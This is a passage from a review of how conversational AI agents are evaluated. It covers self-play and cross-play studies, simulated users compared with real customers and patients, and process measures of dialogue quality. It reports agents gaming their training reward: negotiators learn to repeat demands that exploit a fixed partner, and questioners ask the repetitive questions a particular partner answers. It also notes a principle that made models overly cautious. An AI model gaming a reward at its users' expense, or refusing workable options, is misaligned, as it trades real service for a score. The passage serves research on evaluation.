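| Rewards and simulation | Imitation model | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% |
| Imitation only | People | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Rewards and simulation | People | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The strongest of the four negotiators made the most deals with the imitation model and the fewest with people. Its lead of almost three points over the imitation model disappeared when each negotiated with people. It had learnt to repeat the same demand in new words, which got the imitation model to concede, but people often walked away, even though both sides then got nothing. When it replaced the imitation model as negotiator, the two players' combined points rose from 10.9 to 12.5 with the imitation model as partner but fell from 10.5 to 8.8 with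 a human partner.

The trained negotiator outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, whereas the imitator lost to them by 4.7 to 5.8. When the trained negotiator reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points. Which negotiator is better depends on whether a failed deal matters, but this trade-off did not show up in the test with a machine partner.

Later work tried other ways to limit drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, treated translation as a game between programs and added two constraints to the reward. One favoured text to which a language model assigns high probability, to protect the grammar, and the other tied the words to pictures, to protect their meaning. Programs trained with both constraints communicated best. *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (2018) likens the codes of paired programs to the private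 languages that some twins develop. It has each program talk to several partners in turn, so that a code only one partner understands is of little use. The programs' conversations stayed readable, and they did no worse at the task.

Drift also affects current language models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes models rewarded only for correct final answers. Their written reasoning becomes ungrammatical and occasionally illegible, and some words change their meaning. No partner has to understand this reasoning, so it isn't evidence that the models' messages to others also drift. The cause is the same, though, because the reward depends on the outcome and not on the wording.

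### The GuessWhich study

Alice, the program that answers players' questions about a hidden picture in GuessWhich, came from self-play research. Das and Kottur (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a questioner and an answerer to imitate human conversations about pictures. They then had the two play together and rewarded them for identifying the picture. In a pool of about 10,000 pictures, the average rank they gave the right one improved from about 1,000th to about 500th.

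Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested whether people would benefit too. They replaced the questioner with online workers and split the 560 games evenly between the original answerer and the retrained one. People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the original and 7.19 with the retrained version. If the two answerers were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 44% of the time (p = 0.44). The players' ratings of the two versions didn't differ significantly on any of six qualities. With either version, players needed about a quarter fewer guesses than someone clicking at random.

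The researchers concluded that improvement when programs work with each other doesn't seem to predict improvement when they work with people. Their results for all six pairings support a more specific explanation. The table gives the average number of guesses for each pairing, so lower is better.

| Who asks the questions | Original answerer | Retrained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 7.2 |
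| Original questioner | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Retrained questioner | 4.7 | 4.7 |

When the programs played each other, using the retrained questioner saved 0.9 guesses with the original answerer and 0.6 with the retrained one. Using the retrained answerer saved 0.3 guesses with the original questioner and none with the retrained one. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the questioner. The original questioner tended to repeat itself, and the retrained one had learnt to ask questions its partner answers well. People asked their own questions in their games with the answerer, so they had little to gain from the new one.

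The results also don't rule out a small benefit. Each average has a margin of error of about half a guess, so the difference of 0.33 has a margin of about 0.76. The retrained answerer could be anywhere from 0.4 guesses better for people to 1.1 guesses worse, and the gain of 0.3 that it brought the original questioner lies within that range. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggested pairing the retrained questioner with a person who answers, but they didn't run that test.

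A success rate measures a pair of players, so separating their contributions requires testing several pairings. *GPTNT* (2026) does this for current models with a bomb-defusal game in which a "Defuser" and an "Expert" must cooperate by talking. Across 25 pairings, success ranged from 6.4% to 40.9%. The Defuser mattered more, and a strong Expert couldn't make up for a weak Defuser. As Defuser, Sonnet succeeded in 39.1% of games with a copy of itself as Expert, 40.9% with Gemini, and between 20.9% and 32.7% with three other models. Its self-play score would have predicted its success rate well with Gemini but poorly with the other three.

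### The shared-dot game

In the shared-dot game of Fried and colleagues, each player sees seven dots, four to six of which the other player can also see. The researchers compared an earlier system with their own, which works out which dots the partner means, keeps track of the dots already mentioned, and favours descriptions from which it could itself identify the dots. Both systems learnt from 5,191 successful games between people. The table gives their success rates in self-play and those of human pairs coached by another team.

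| Dots in common | Earlier system | New system | Coached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.7% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 66.0% | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| 6 | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.0% |

The researchers then had online workers play on boards with four dots in common, each time with one of the two systems or with another worker. Both systems did worse with people than with their own copies, so self-play had overstated how well they would do with people. It had also understated the difference between them. With people, the new system succeeded 50% more often than the earlier one, compared with 23% more often in self-play on boards of this kind.

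The ranking also held when the researchers kept only the games of more skilled players, wherever they set the skill cutoff. But people who usually succeeded with other people succeeded much less often with the new system. The self-play scores don't show this gap, and on the easiest boards the system's self-play score was even higher than that of coached people.

### When a ranking carries over

The different outcomes of these studies make sense if a pair's success has several sources. For system i in one role and partner j in the other, it can be written as

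success(i, j) = average + aᵢ + bⱼ + fᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is what the system contributes in its own role, bⱼ is what the partner contributes, and fᵢⱼ is how well the two suit each other. In self-play, the difference between systems 1 and 2 is

(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) + (f₁₁ − f₂₂)

With a person H in the second role, it is

(a₁ − a₂) + (f₁H − f₂H)

The b terms disappear because the person now does that part of the work. In GuessWhich, almost all of the gain was in b, the questioner's contribution, so people saw none of it. Lewis and colleagues kept their negotiators' partner frozen, so b never changed. The negotiators gained largely by fitting that partner, and they fit people poorly.

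The shared-dot game avoids both problems. Each system can take either side, so better understanding of descriptions raises a and b together. The systems also learnt only from games between people. The researchers used self-play to tune one setting, but this changed the success rate by only about two percentage points, so private habits had little chance to develop.

A self-play ranking is therefore most believable when nobody trained the systems against copies of themselves or selected them for their self-play scores, and when the differences are large. Three studies can't establish this as a rule, and all three used programs much weaker than current models. But the formula also suggests a direct check, testing every system with partners it has never interacted with.

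### Testing with unfamiliar partners

In cross-play, agents from different developers play together without joint practice or prior agreement. Researchers call the ability this measures zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem to a tiny game. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal himself.

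If both players know that "on" means cat, using the light earns them 10 points. If Bob interprets the light as Alice intended with probability p, it earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. This exceeds the guaranteed 5 points from removing the wall only if p is above 75%. Two strangers have no reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat and did well with its own copy. GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog, so the two models lost points when paired with each other. In their written reasoning, each justified its choice as the usual or natural one. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it did worse. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

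When the agents were given a short written principle to avoid any signal that could just as well mean the opposite, they consistently removed the wall. The principle reduced failures in six of nine such games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have worked out a convention while playing.

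Newer models do much better in a related test, in which a model writes and repeatedly improves a program that plays a game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and may give only a few fixed kinds of hint. Hanabi is far from free conversation, but it makes private conventions easy to detect. The last two columns show average scores with bots that learnt from human games and with a bot that follows human players' conventions.

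| Player | With itself | With a separate run of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the human-convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained in self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Network trained to avoid private conventions | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the human conventions in writing | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

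The network with the best self-play score did worst with every other partner. An easy form of cross-play pairs separate training runs of one method. The network in the second row scored almost as well with a separate run as with itself, but only 5.2 with the bot that follows human conventions. Passing such a test is therefore not sufficient for playing well with strangers, though it is necessary, as Chirra and colleagues note.

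A second card game, Yokai, gives the clearest case of systems that score equally in self-play but not with other partners. In one version, a network trained in self-play and programs written by GPT-6 Astra both averaged 7.5 when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with partners from separate runs, the network scored 1.6 and Astra's programs scored 7.3.

Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise their score either with a copy of themselves or with independently made partners. More capable models did better at whichever goal they were given. But when told to maximise the score with a copy, they also showed a larger gap between their scores with copies and with separate runs. Choosing systems by self-play score can therefore select for private conventions without anyone intending it, even among more capable models.

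When language models play directly, without writing a program first, mixed teams often do about as well as their members' scores with their own copies would suggest. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, while teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 16 models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Most cooperated with other models no more than with their own copies, so self-play gave a rough upper limit on their cooperation with other models.

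Tests in ordinary language are fewer, and their results differ on how copies compare with people. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 356 conversations in which one partner describes pictures of objects without obvious names and the other has to find them. They tested people and AI models in all four combinations of the two roles. Human pairs build up shared names and need fewer words each round, but the models kept giving long descriptions, and accuracy fell from round to round. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) contrasts this with a similar study in which pairs of models were almost perfectly accurate and beat human pairs, though the models shortened their descriptions only when explicitly told to. The games and instructions differed, so a self-play result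 may not hold even in a slightly different version of the same task.

Cross-play does not have to take more games than self-play. If a laboratory compares five models and wants 1,570 games for each, enough to detect a rise in success from 50% to 55%, self-play takes 7,850 games. A full grid of 25 pairings takes the same number at 314 games per pairing, and every model still plays 1,570 games in each role, spread over five partners. The extra work is in obtaining and running the other models. Five partners are also a small sample, and a model's average can change a good deal when one of them is replaced. Evaluators should name the partners and publish the whole grid, so that readers can look up results for the kind of partner they care about.

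## Simulated users compared with real ones

Companies that deploy agents care mainly about how well they serve customers, but evaluators usually test agents with simulated users. Whether this works depends on whether they want to compare two agents or estimate how often one will succeed, because tests with simulated users can rank agents correctly and still give the wrong success rate for every one of them.

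### How a language model plays a user

To simulate a user, the evaluator gives a language model a hidden goal, some facts, a manner and a rule for stopping. In one of τ-bench's shop tasks, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The facts are the customer's name, postcode and order number, and the manner is that of someone who cares about details. The model replies to the agent one message at a time, then writes an agreed marker to end the conversation when the customer has finished. Evaluators often set a maximum length too, in case the model never writes the marker.

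Because the model playing the user has read all the facts, the evaluator has to keep it from revealing them too early. In *ToolTurns*, one simulated user starts by asking when an upcoming "big game" is, and should mention the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October only when the agent asks. A second call to the model can check each message for eleven kinds of fault, and a third rewrites the faulty ones. People who compared 120 rewritten messages with the originals preferred the rewritten version 63.3% of the time.

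*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules, instead of a language model, to choose the simulated customer's next move, such as supplying a fact or correcting a mistake. One call to a model first records what the agent asked and which requirements it missed. After the rules choose a move, another call puts it into words. The researchers compared this with a simulated user that had the whole scenario and made its own decisions. That user often ended the conversation too early or lost track of the difficult request that the test was building up to.

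The way facts are presented also affects the score. On 200 test cases, agents passed 36.5% with the rule-guided user and 43.5% when software presented the prescribed facts in set sentences. Replaying recorded messages causes a different problem, because the user's messages respond to what the original agent said and so help or hinder the next agent depending on how well the original one did. When Chen and colleagues took the user's messages from a conversation in which one model had passed and gave them to a model that had failed, the second model passed 45.8% of the time. Replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6% of results.

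### How simulated users differ from people

The table compares GPT-4o with people in the role of a τ-bench customer. The first two rows come from Seshadri and colleagues, and the others from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, whose study replaced the simulated customer with 451 people.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Contain polite words such as "please" | 39.2% | 19.9% |
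| Contain a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Are very short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Change to a new approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tend to disclose too much at once. A person might start by saying they need help with a return, while a simulated customer gives a name, an email address, an order number and a date in the same message. When the agent makes a mistake, people sometimes get angry and accuse it, but simulated customers politely suggest something else. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode". An agent that talks only to simulated customers therefore gets little practice at asking for missing details, interpreting a two-word reply or dealing with a complaint.

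Language models playing users tend to act like assistants, probably because developers train them to be helpful assistants and a prompt doesn't undo that training. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play a user asking a quiz question. The assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer, and GPT-4o supplied one 61% of the time. It also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real person had. The researchers had told it to write briefly and make occasional typing errors, but a program that detects machine-written text still rated its messages only 3% likely to be human, compared with 90% for messages from real users.

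More capable models are not reliably better at playing users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored 31 simulated users on an index from 0 to 100, which averages six measures. Four compare behaviour, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares the ratings that simulated users and people give the agent afterwards. For each feature of behaviour, the score is

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

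where M is the model's figure and H the human one. If half of a model's messages are polite and only a quarter of people's are, the similarity is 100 × 2 × 25 / 75 = 67. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and apart from the GPT models, a higher place in users' general ranking of chatbots did not reliably go with a higher score.

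Better instructions may not be enough either. In a small trial, the same researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect what they had learnt about real customers. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Shop customers from four countries

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether such differences change the success rate. They used GPT-4o as the agent throughout, so any change in its score had to come from the customer or from chance. They first ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer.

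| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The nine-point difference between the two Sonnet models is larger than the run-to-run variation of about three points. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in its training data, which would make it an unusually well-informed simulated user. In tests by Chen and colleagues, replacing the model behind the simulated user changed pass rates by at most 4%, perhaps because fixed rules left the model fewer decisions to make. A company that compares this month's agent with last month's should at least use the same simulated user for both.

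To choose 18 retail tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran each of the 115 tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each group. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each did two tasks from the harder half and two from the easier half, and was told to follow the customer's goal but otherwise talk as they normally would.

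The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. It had succeeded 50% of the time with the simulated customer, because the design gave equal weight to each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%. The overall gap is less than five points, but the gaps at some levels were larger and went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%.

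To keep such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues use an expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

Here humanᵢ and simulatedᵢ are the success rates at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at that level. A perfect simulation would have an error of 0. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The six levels have roughly equal weight, so the two levels above account for (30.8 + 21.0) / 6 = 8.6 of those points.

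The results also differed between groups of Americans. The researchers recruited white participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Participants outside the United States were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
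| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |

After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between countries were not significant. The gap between the dialects was widest among people aged 55 and over, but that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The study can't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because the two groups also differed in race and perhaps in other, unmeasured ways.

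The simulated customer's average of 50% is very close for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluator who compared the simulation only with white participants would have thought the average was accurate.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who had caused the failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. People misunderstood things or carried out only part of their instructions, as real customers do. But the participants were playing a part and had to remember details, such as wanting a quieter keyboard, from a page of instructions. Real customers already know what they want, so they might cause fewer failures, and the agent might do better than 45.2%.

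### How much of the gap is chance

The difficulty levels are based on only five runs per task, which makes the calibration error look larger than it is. Suppose the agent would succeed at a task 30% of the time with either simulated customers or people. It would still fail all five simulated runs 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and the task's recorded success rate would then be 0%. The calibration error would count this as a 30-point gap between simulated customers and people. Tasks on which the agent succeeded all five times by luck produce a gap in the opposite direction.

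With only three tasks per level, the expected calibration error would be roughly 10 points even if people and simulated customers were interchangeable. This estimate uses the τ-bench results of Yao and colleagues, in which GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on average and slightly under 25% eight times in a row. It assumes that task difficulty follows a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) that fits both figures. Under that assumption, tasks with no successes in five runs have a true success rate of about 13%, and tasks with five successes have one of about 92%.

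By that estimate, the 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English are little more than noise, and perhaps two thirds of the 15.1 points for all Americans could be noise too. The 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and the 30.8% success rate on the hardest tasks, which is well above 13%, are harder to explain as noise. The difference in success between the dialects doesn't depend on the difficulty levels, because it compares two groups of people on the same tasks.

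The levels were also unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different level. Some would have moved in any second set of five runs, even without that change.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by basing each task's difficulty on its average success rate across all their simulated users. They also had three separate groups of people do every task, and the error between one group and another was 8.1 points. The error was only slightly larger, 9.6 points, when GPT-4o played the customer, but it was 22.0 points with the worst simulated user.

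In that study, the agent, GPT-5.2, had an overall success rate of 63.6% with people and a higher rate with most general-purpose simulated customers, up to 77.8%. The human figure comes from three conversations for each of 165 tasks, so its standard error is only about two points. The 77.8% is partly due to chance because it is the highest of many results, but chance wouldn't put most of the simulated customers above the human rate.

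### More realistic and more difficult users

If ordinary simulated users are too easy, more realistic ones should lower the success rate. Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. It learnt to write the person's messages instead of the assistant's, given a short summary of what the person wanted. They then had it bring 65 mathematics and programming problems to GPT-4o, ten times each. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

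The researchers regard the lower figure as the better estimate of how GPT-4o does with people. UserLM-8b resembled real users more closely in its choice of words and in when it ended a conversation. But nobody gave the 65 problems to people, so the true success rate is unknown. UserLM-8b also added requirements that weren't in the original task, such as forbidding certain programming functions, more often than GPT-4o did when simulating users (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users do this too, but if UserLM-8b does it more often than they do, the lower figure is too low.

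Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested UserLM-8b as a τ-bench customer, and it scored 62.0 on their index of similarity to real people, against 71.2 for GPT-4o. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Success rates were lower with all four models built specially to imitate people than with real people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. A lower success rate does not by itself show that a simulated customer is realistic, because it can result from the customer forgetting the order number as well as from realistic vagueness.

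Other researchers make simulated users difficult on purpose. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) look for the most difficult customer who still honestly wants the task done. One call to a language model tracks which of the customer's goals are complete, a second plans the next move, and a third writes the message. For each task, the program tries planning instructions in up to 20 conversations, keeps the instructions that make the agent fail, and has a model write variations on them. The customer may reveal information late or press the agent on an unresolved point, but must eventually supply everything the agent needs. Language-model judges discard conversations in which the customer is inconsistent, repetitive or obstructive.

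With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, the success rate fell from 58.8% with an ordinary simulated customer to 38.4% with the difficult one, and the probability of succeeding four times in a row fell from 32% to 10%. Difficult customers that other researchers had written by hand reduced performance less on average. Emotional customers didn't lower the success rate (60.8%). Customers who sent their request in fragments lowered it only to 57.2%, but cut the probability of four successes in a row to 14.4%.

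The program searches for the tactics that work best against a particular agent on a particular task, and few customers would use them. These figures can therefore help a developer find failures before customers do, but they would mislead anyone trying to estimate how many customers will get their keyboards exchanged.

### Patients

A customer in a τ-bench task has written instructions about what to ask for, but a patient may not know which symptoms matter. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they normally would.

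When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some described their symptoms incompletely, and some didn't take up the chatbot's correct suggestion.

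The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the people, and their results did not predict where people would fail. Newer chatbots may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, so the human success rates may be out of date. But a simulated patient who reports every symptom clearly would not show whether the newer chatbots have improved at this.

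It also matters which people a simulated patient resembles. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians* (2025), which tests how well models direct patients to the right hospital department, supports its use of GPT-4o as the patient by comparing it with three physicians who played patients. GPT-4o came closest to them on all four measures. But physicians know which symptoms a doctor needs to hear about, so a simulated patient that talks like one probably talks more clearly than the public does.

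### Ranking agents and estimating their success rates

For agent i, the success rate with simulated users can be written as

simulatedᵢ = humanᵢ + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that applies to all agents, such as the effect of customers who are too polite, and eᵢ is an error specific to one agent. The difference between two agents is then

simulated₁ − simulated₂ = (human₁ − human₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The common error b drops out, so a ranking is right as long as the agent-specific errors differ by less than the agents' true success rates do. The simulated success rate is right only if b and eᵢ are both small or cancel each other out. Two invented simulators show that the ranking can be right when the success rate is wrong, and the reverse.

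| | Agent A | Agent B | What is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 60% | 50% | |
| Simulator 1 | 78% | 68% | The ranking |
| Simulator 2 | 52% | 58% | The average rate, but not the ranking |

Bodhwani and colleagues replaced τ²-bench's cooperative retail customer with six types that differed in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness, and tested 12 versions of one agent. The average success rate fell from 47% to 27%, but the versions' rankings with the original customer and with the new ones still had a correlation of 0.83. The ranking was easy to preserve because the researchers had deliberately weakened some of the versions, for example by cutting their replies short.

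They also compared 25 agents that varied widely in ability. A language model that judged the simulated conversations ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the database check (correlation 0.94), and using a different model for the simulated customer lowered the correlation only to 0.93. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the judge picked the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. Among the stronger half of the agents, 55% of pairs were this close, and companies usually face choices like these. Making no choice when the judge's scores were too close to call halved the error rate on the remaining pairs, to 14.8%.

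No real customers took part in that comparison. The judge and the database check scored the same simulated conversations, so they could produce the same ranking even if conversations with real customers would produce a different one. The studies by Seshadri and colleagues and by Zhou, Sun and colleagues did include people, but each used only one agent, so they test the success rate and not the ranking of agents.

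*SimulatorArena* comes closer to testing both, with 909 conversations in which people worked with a chatbot on mathematics or a document. When simulated users had a profile of a person's background and writing style, their ratings of the chatbots correlated with people's own ratings at about 0.7. This correlation is moderately strong, but it concerns opinions of the chatbot more than success at a task. In the hospital study, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-Chat as the simulated patient left the models' relative performance largely unchanged. This does not show that the results would hold for real patients, because both simulated patients could be unusually clear.

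Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. A small set is enough to check a success rate, since estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 385 conversations with people. At nine minutes each and $12 an hour, these cost about $690. Checking which of two agents is better when they differ by five points takes about eight times as many conversations. Simulation therefore saves the most money on close rankings, but its errors also matter most there and are most expensive for people to check.

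### Ten deliberate faults

Evaluators need to be able to recognise a bad simulated user before they rely on it. Several research groups have built tests for this, and *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the τ-bench study, checks whether these tests work. The researchers started from real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps, games and design files. A program drew up a profile of each person's goal, requirements and style, and GPT-5.6 Terra played that person with a new agent. The researchers then introduced one fault at a time into the simulated user and checked whether each test gave the faulty version a lower score.

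| What the fault damages | Faults |
|---|---|
| The comparison between agents | Favours one agent; stays critical of every agent because the real person was annoyed with the original one |
| Resemblance to users in general | Approves broken work; stops too early; states all requirements at the start |
| Resemblance to the particular person | Pursues a different goal; drops requirements; writes in another style; changes language; does the agent's debugging |

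The researchers adapted four existing collections of measures and counted a fault as caught if any measure in a collection reliably fell. The measures from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together (a test that reconstructs programmers' sessions with agents) each caught six faults, those from VISTA (a toolkit for simulating users) caught five, and the index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues caught none. That index compares word use and similar features across a whole population of customer-service conversations, so it may suit other faults and other kinds of task.

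None of the four caught favouritism towards one agent. A customer who excuses an agent's errors can sound natural in any one conversation, and the bias shows only when you compare how the same customer treats different agents. Because favouritism helps some agents more than others, it can reverse a ranking. Approval of broken work was also hard to catch, and some of the overall scores rose when simulated users gave it.

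The fault also occurs without anyone introducing it. In one session the person wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a video channel. One agent produced the two image files, and another produced only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a set of measures that detected all ten faults. They also designed the faults, so the measures might miss others. The measures were much better at detecting a fault across many conversations than at identifying individual bad conversations. At a threshold strict enough to let through only 5% of conversations with faults in the particular person's goal, requirements or style, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones.

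The researchers then used the new measures to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions. The ranking score measures how closely the ranking of nine agents based on simulated users' reactions matches the ranking based on real users' reactions. The other scores measure how closely the simulated users resemble users in general and the particular person. The simulated users in the first, third and fourth rows use the researchers' own method with different models.

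| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Users in general | The particular person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 with a profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with a profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulated user led on all three scores. SimulatorArena's method ranked the nine agents best, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely on the other two scores, but its tau was 0.44, or 26 pairs in the right order. The same language model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so any bias it has towards certain agents would inflate the agreement between the rankings.

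## Winning a game without conversing well

A success rate is the same for five well-chosen questions as for one question asked five times, as long as both lead to the right object. To tell such conversations apart, researchers use process measures, which describe how a conversation went. Examples include the number of words, turns and repeated questions.

### Two systems with nearly the same score

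In *Beyond Task Success*, Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) compared two programs that ask the questions in GuessWhat?!, a game of finding an object in a photograph. Both programs began by imitating human questions. One, built by Strub and colleagues, then trained on rewards for winning. The other trained on games it played itself, but went back to imitating human questions in every fifth pass through the data, a schedule the researchers call cooperative learning.

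With eight questions per game, the cooperative system won 58.4% of its games and the reward-trained system won 56.3%. With five questions, the reward-trained system was ahead, 56.2% to 53.7%. The two systems asked very different questions, which these similar win rates don't show.

| | Cooperative system | Reward-trained system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct questions, as a share of all questions | 14.2% | 1.0% | 47.9% |
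| Questions about location | 38.5% | 74.8% | 40.0% |
| Questions about colour | 12.5% | 0.1% | 15.5% |

The reward-trained system also repeated a question word for word in 96.5% of its games, compared with 52.2% for the cooperative system. In one game about a picture of doughnuts, it learnt that the target was a doughnut and not on the left, then asked five times in a row whether it was at the top. The answer was yes each time, and the system guessed wrong. The cooperative system asked about pink icing, sprinkles and chocolate, and guessed the right doughnut.

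Asking about location makes sense given the information the other programs receive. The program that answers the questions receives the target's category and position but not the photograph, and the program that makes the final guess receives the same two facts about every object. Mazuecos, Testoni and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of effective and referring questions in GuessWhat?!*, tested the answering program on human questions. It correctly answered 94% of questions about the kind of object, 67% of those about location and 63% of those about colour. Among location questions, it did worst on those about order, such as "the third from the left", which the reward-trained system doesn't ask.

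Training on rewards therefore favoured questions that this particular partner could answer. Programs that learn together can similarly settle on a private code, though these questions are still in English. Shekhar and colleagues concede that simple language may be "an efficient strategy to succeed at the game".

### Distance from human language

Testoni and Bernardi (2021) tested the same two systems again in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*. The reward-trained system repeated a question in 96.5% of games, the cooperative system in 36.8%, and people in 0.8%. The earlier study reported 52.2% for the cooperative system. The system's three training runs in that study varied by only about five points, so variation between runs doesn't fully explain the difference.

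Linguistic divergence combines repetition and four other measures into a single score, which is 0 for human conversations and rises towards 1 as a system's language becomes less like people's. The score is the unweighted average of five gaps, one per measure, each between 0 and 1. For vocabulary and variety, which are higher in human conversations, the gap is 1 minus the ratio of the system's value to the human value. For repetition, the gap is the system's own value.

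| Measure | Cooperative system | Reward-trained system | People | Gap, cooperative | Gap, reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training vocabulary it uses | 36.4% | 12.7% | 73.0% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Entropy of its words (higher means more varied) | 3.66 | 2.42 | 4.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Overlap between questions in the same game | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Games with a repeated question | 36.8% | 96.5% | 0.8% | 0.37 | 0.97 |
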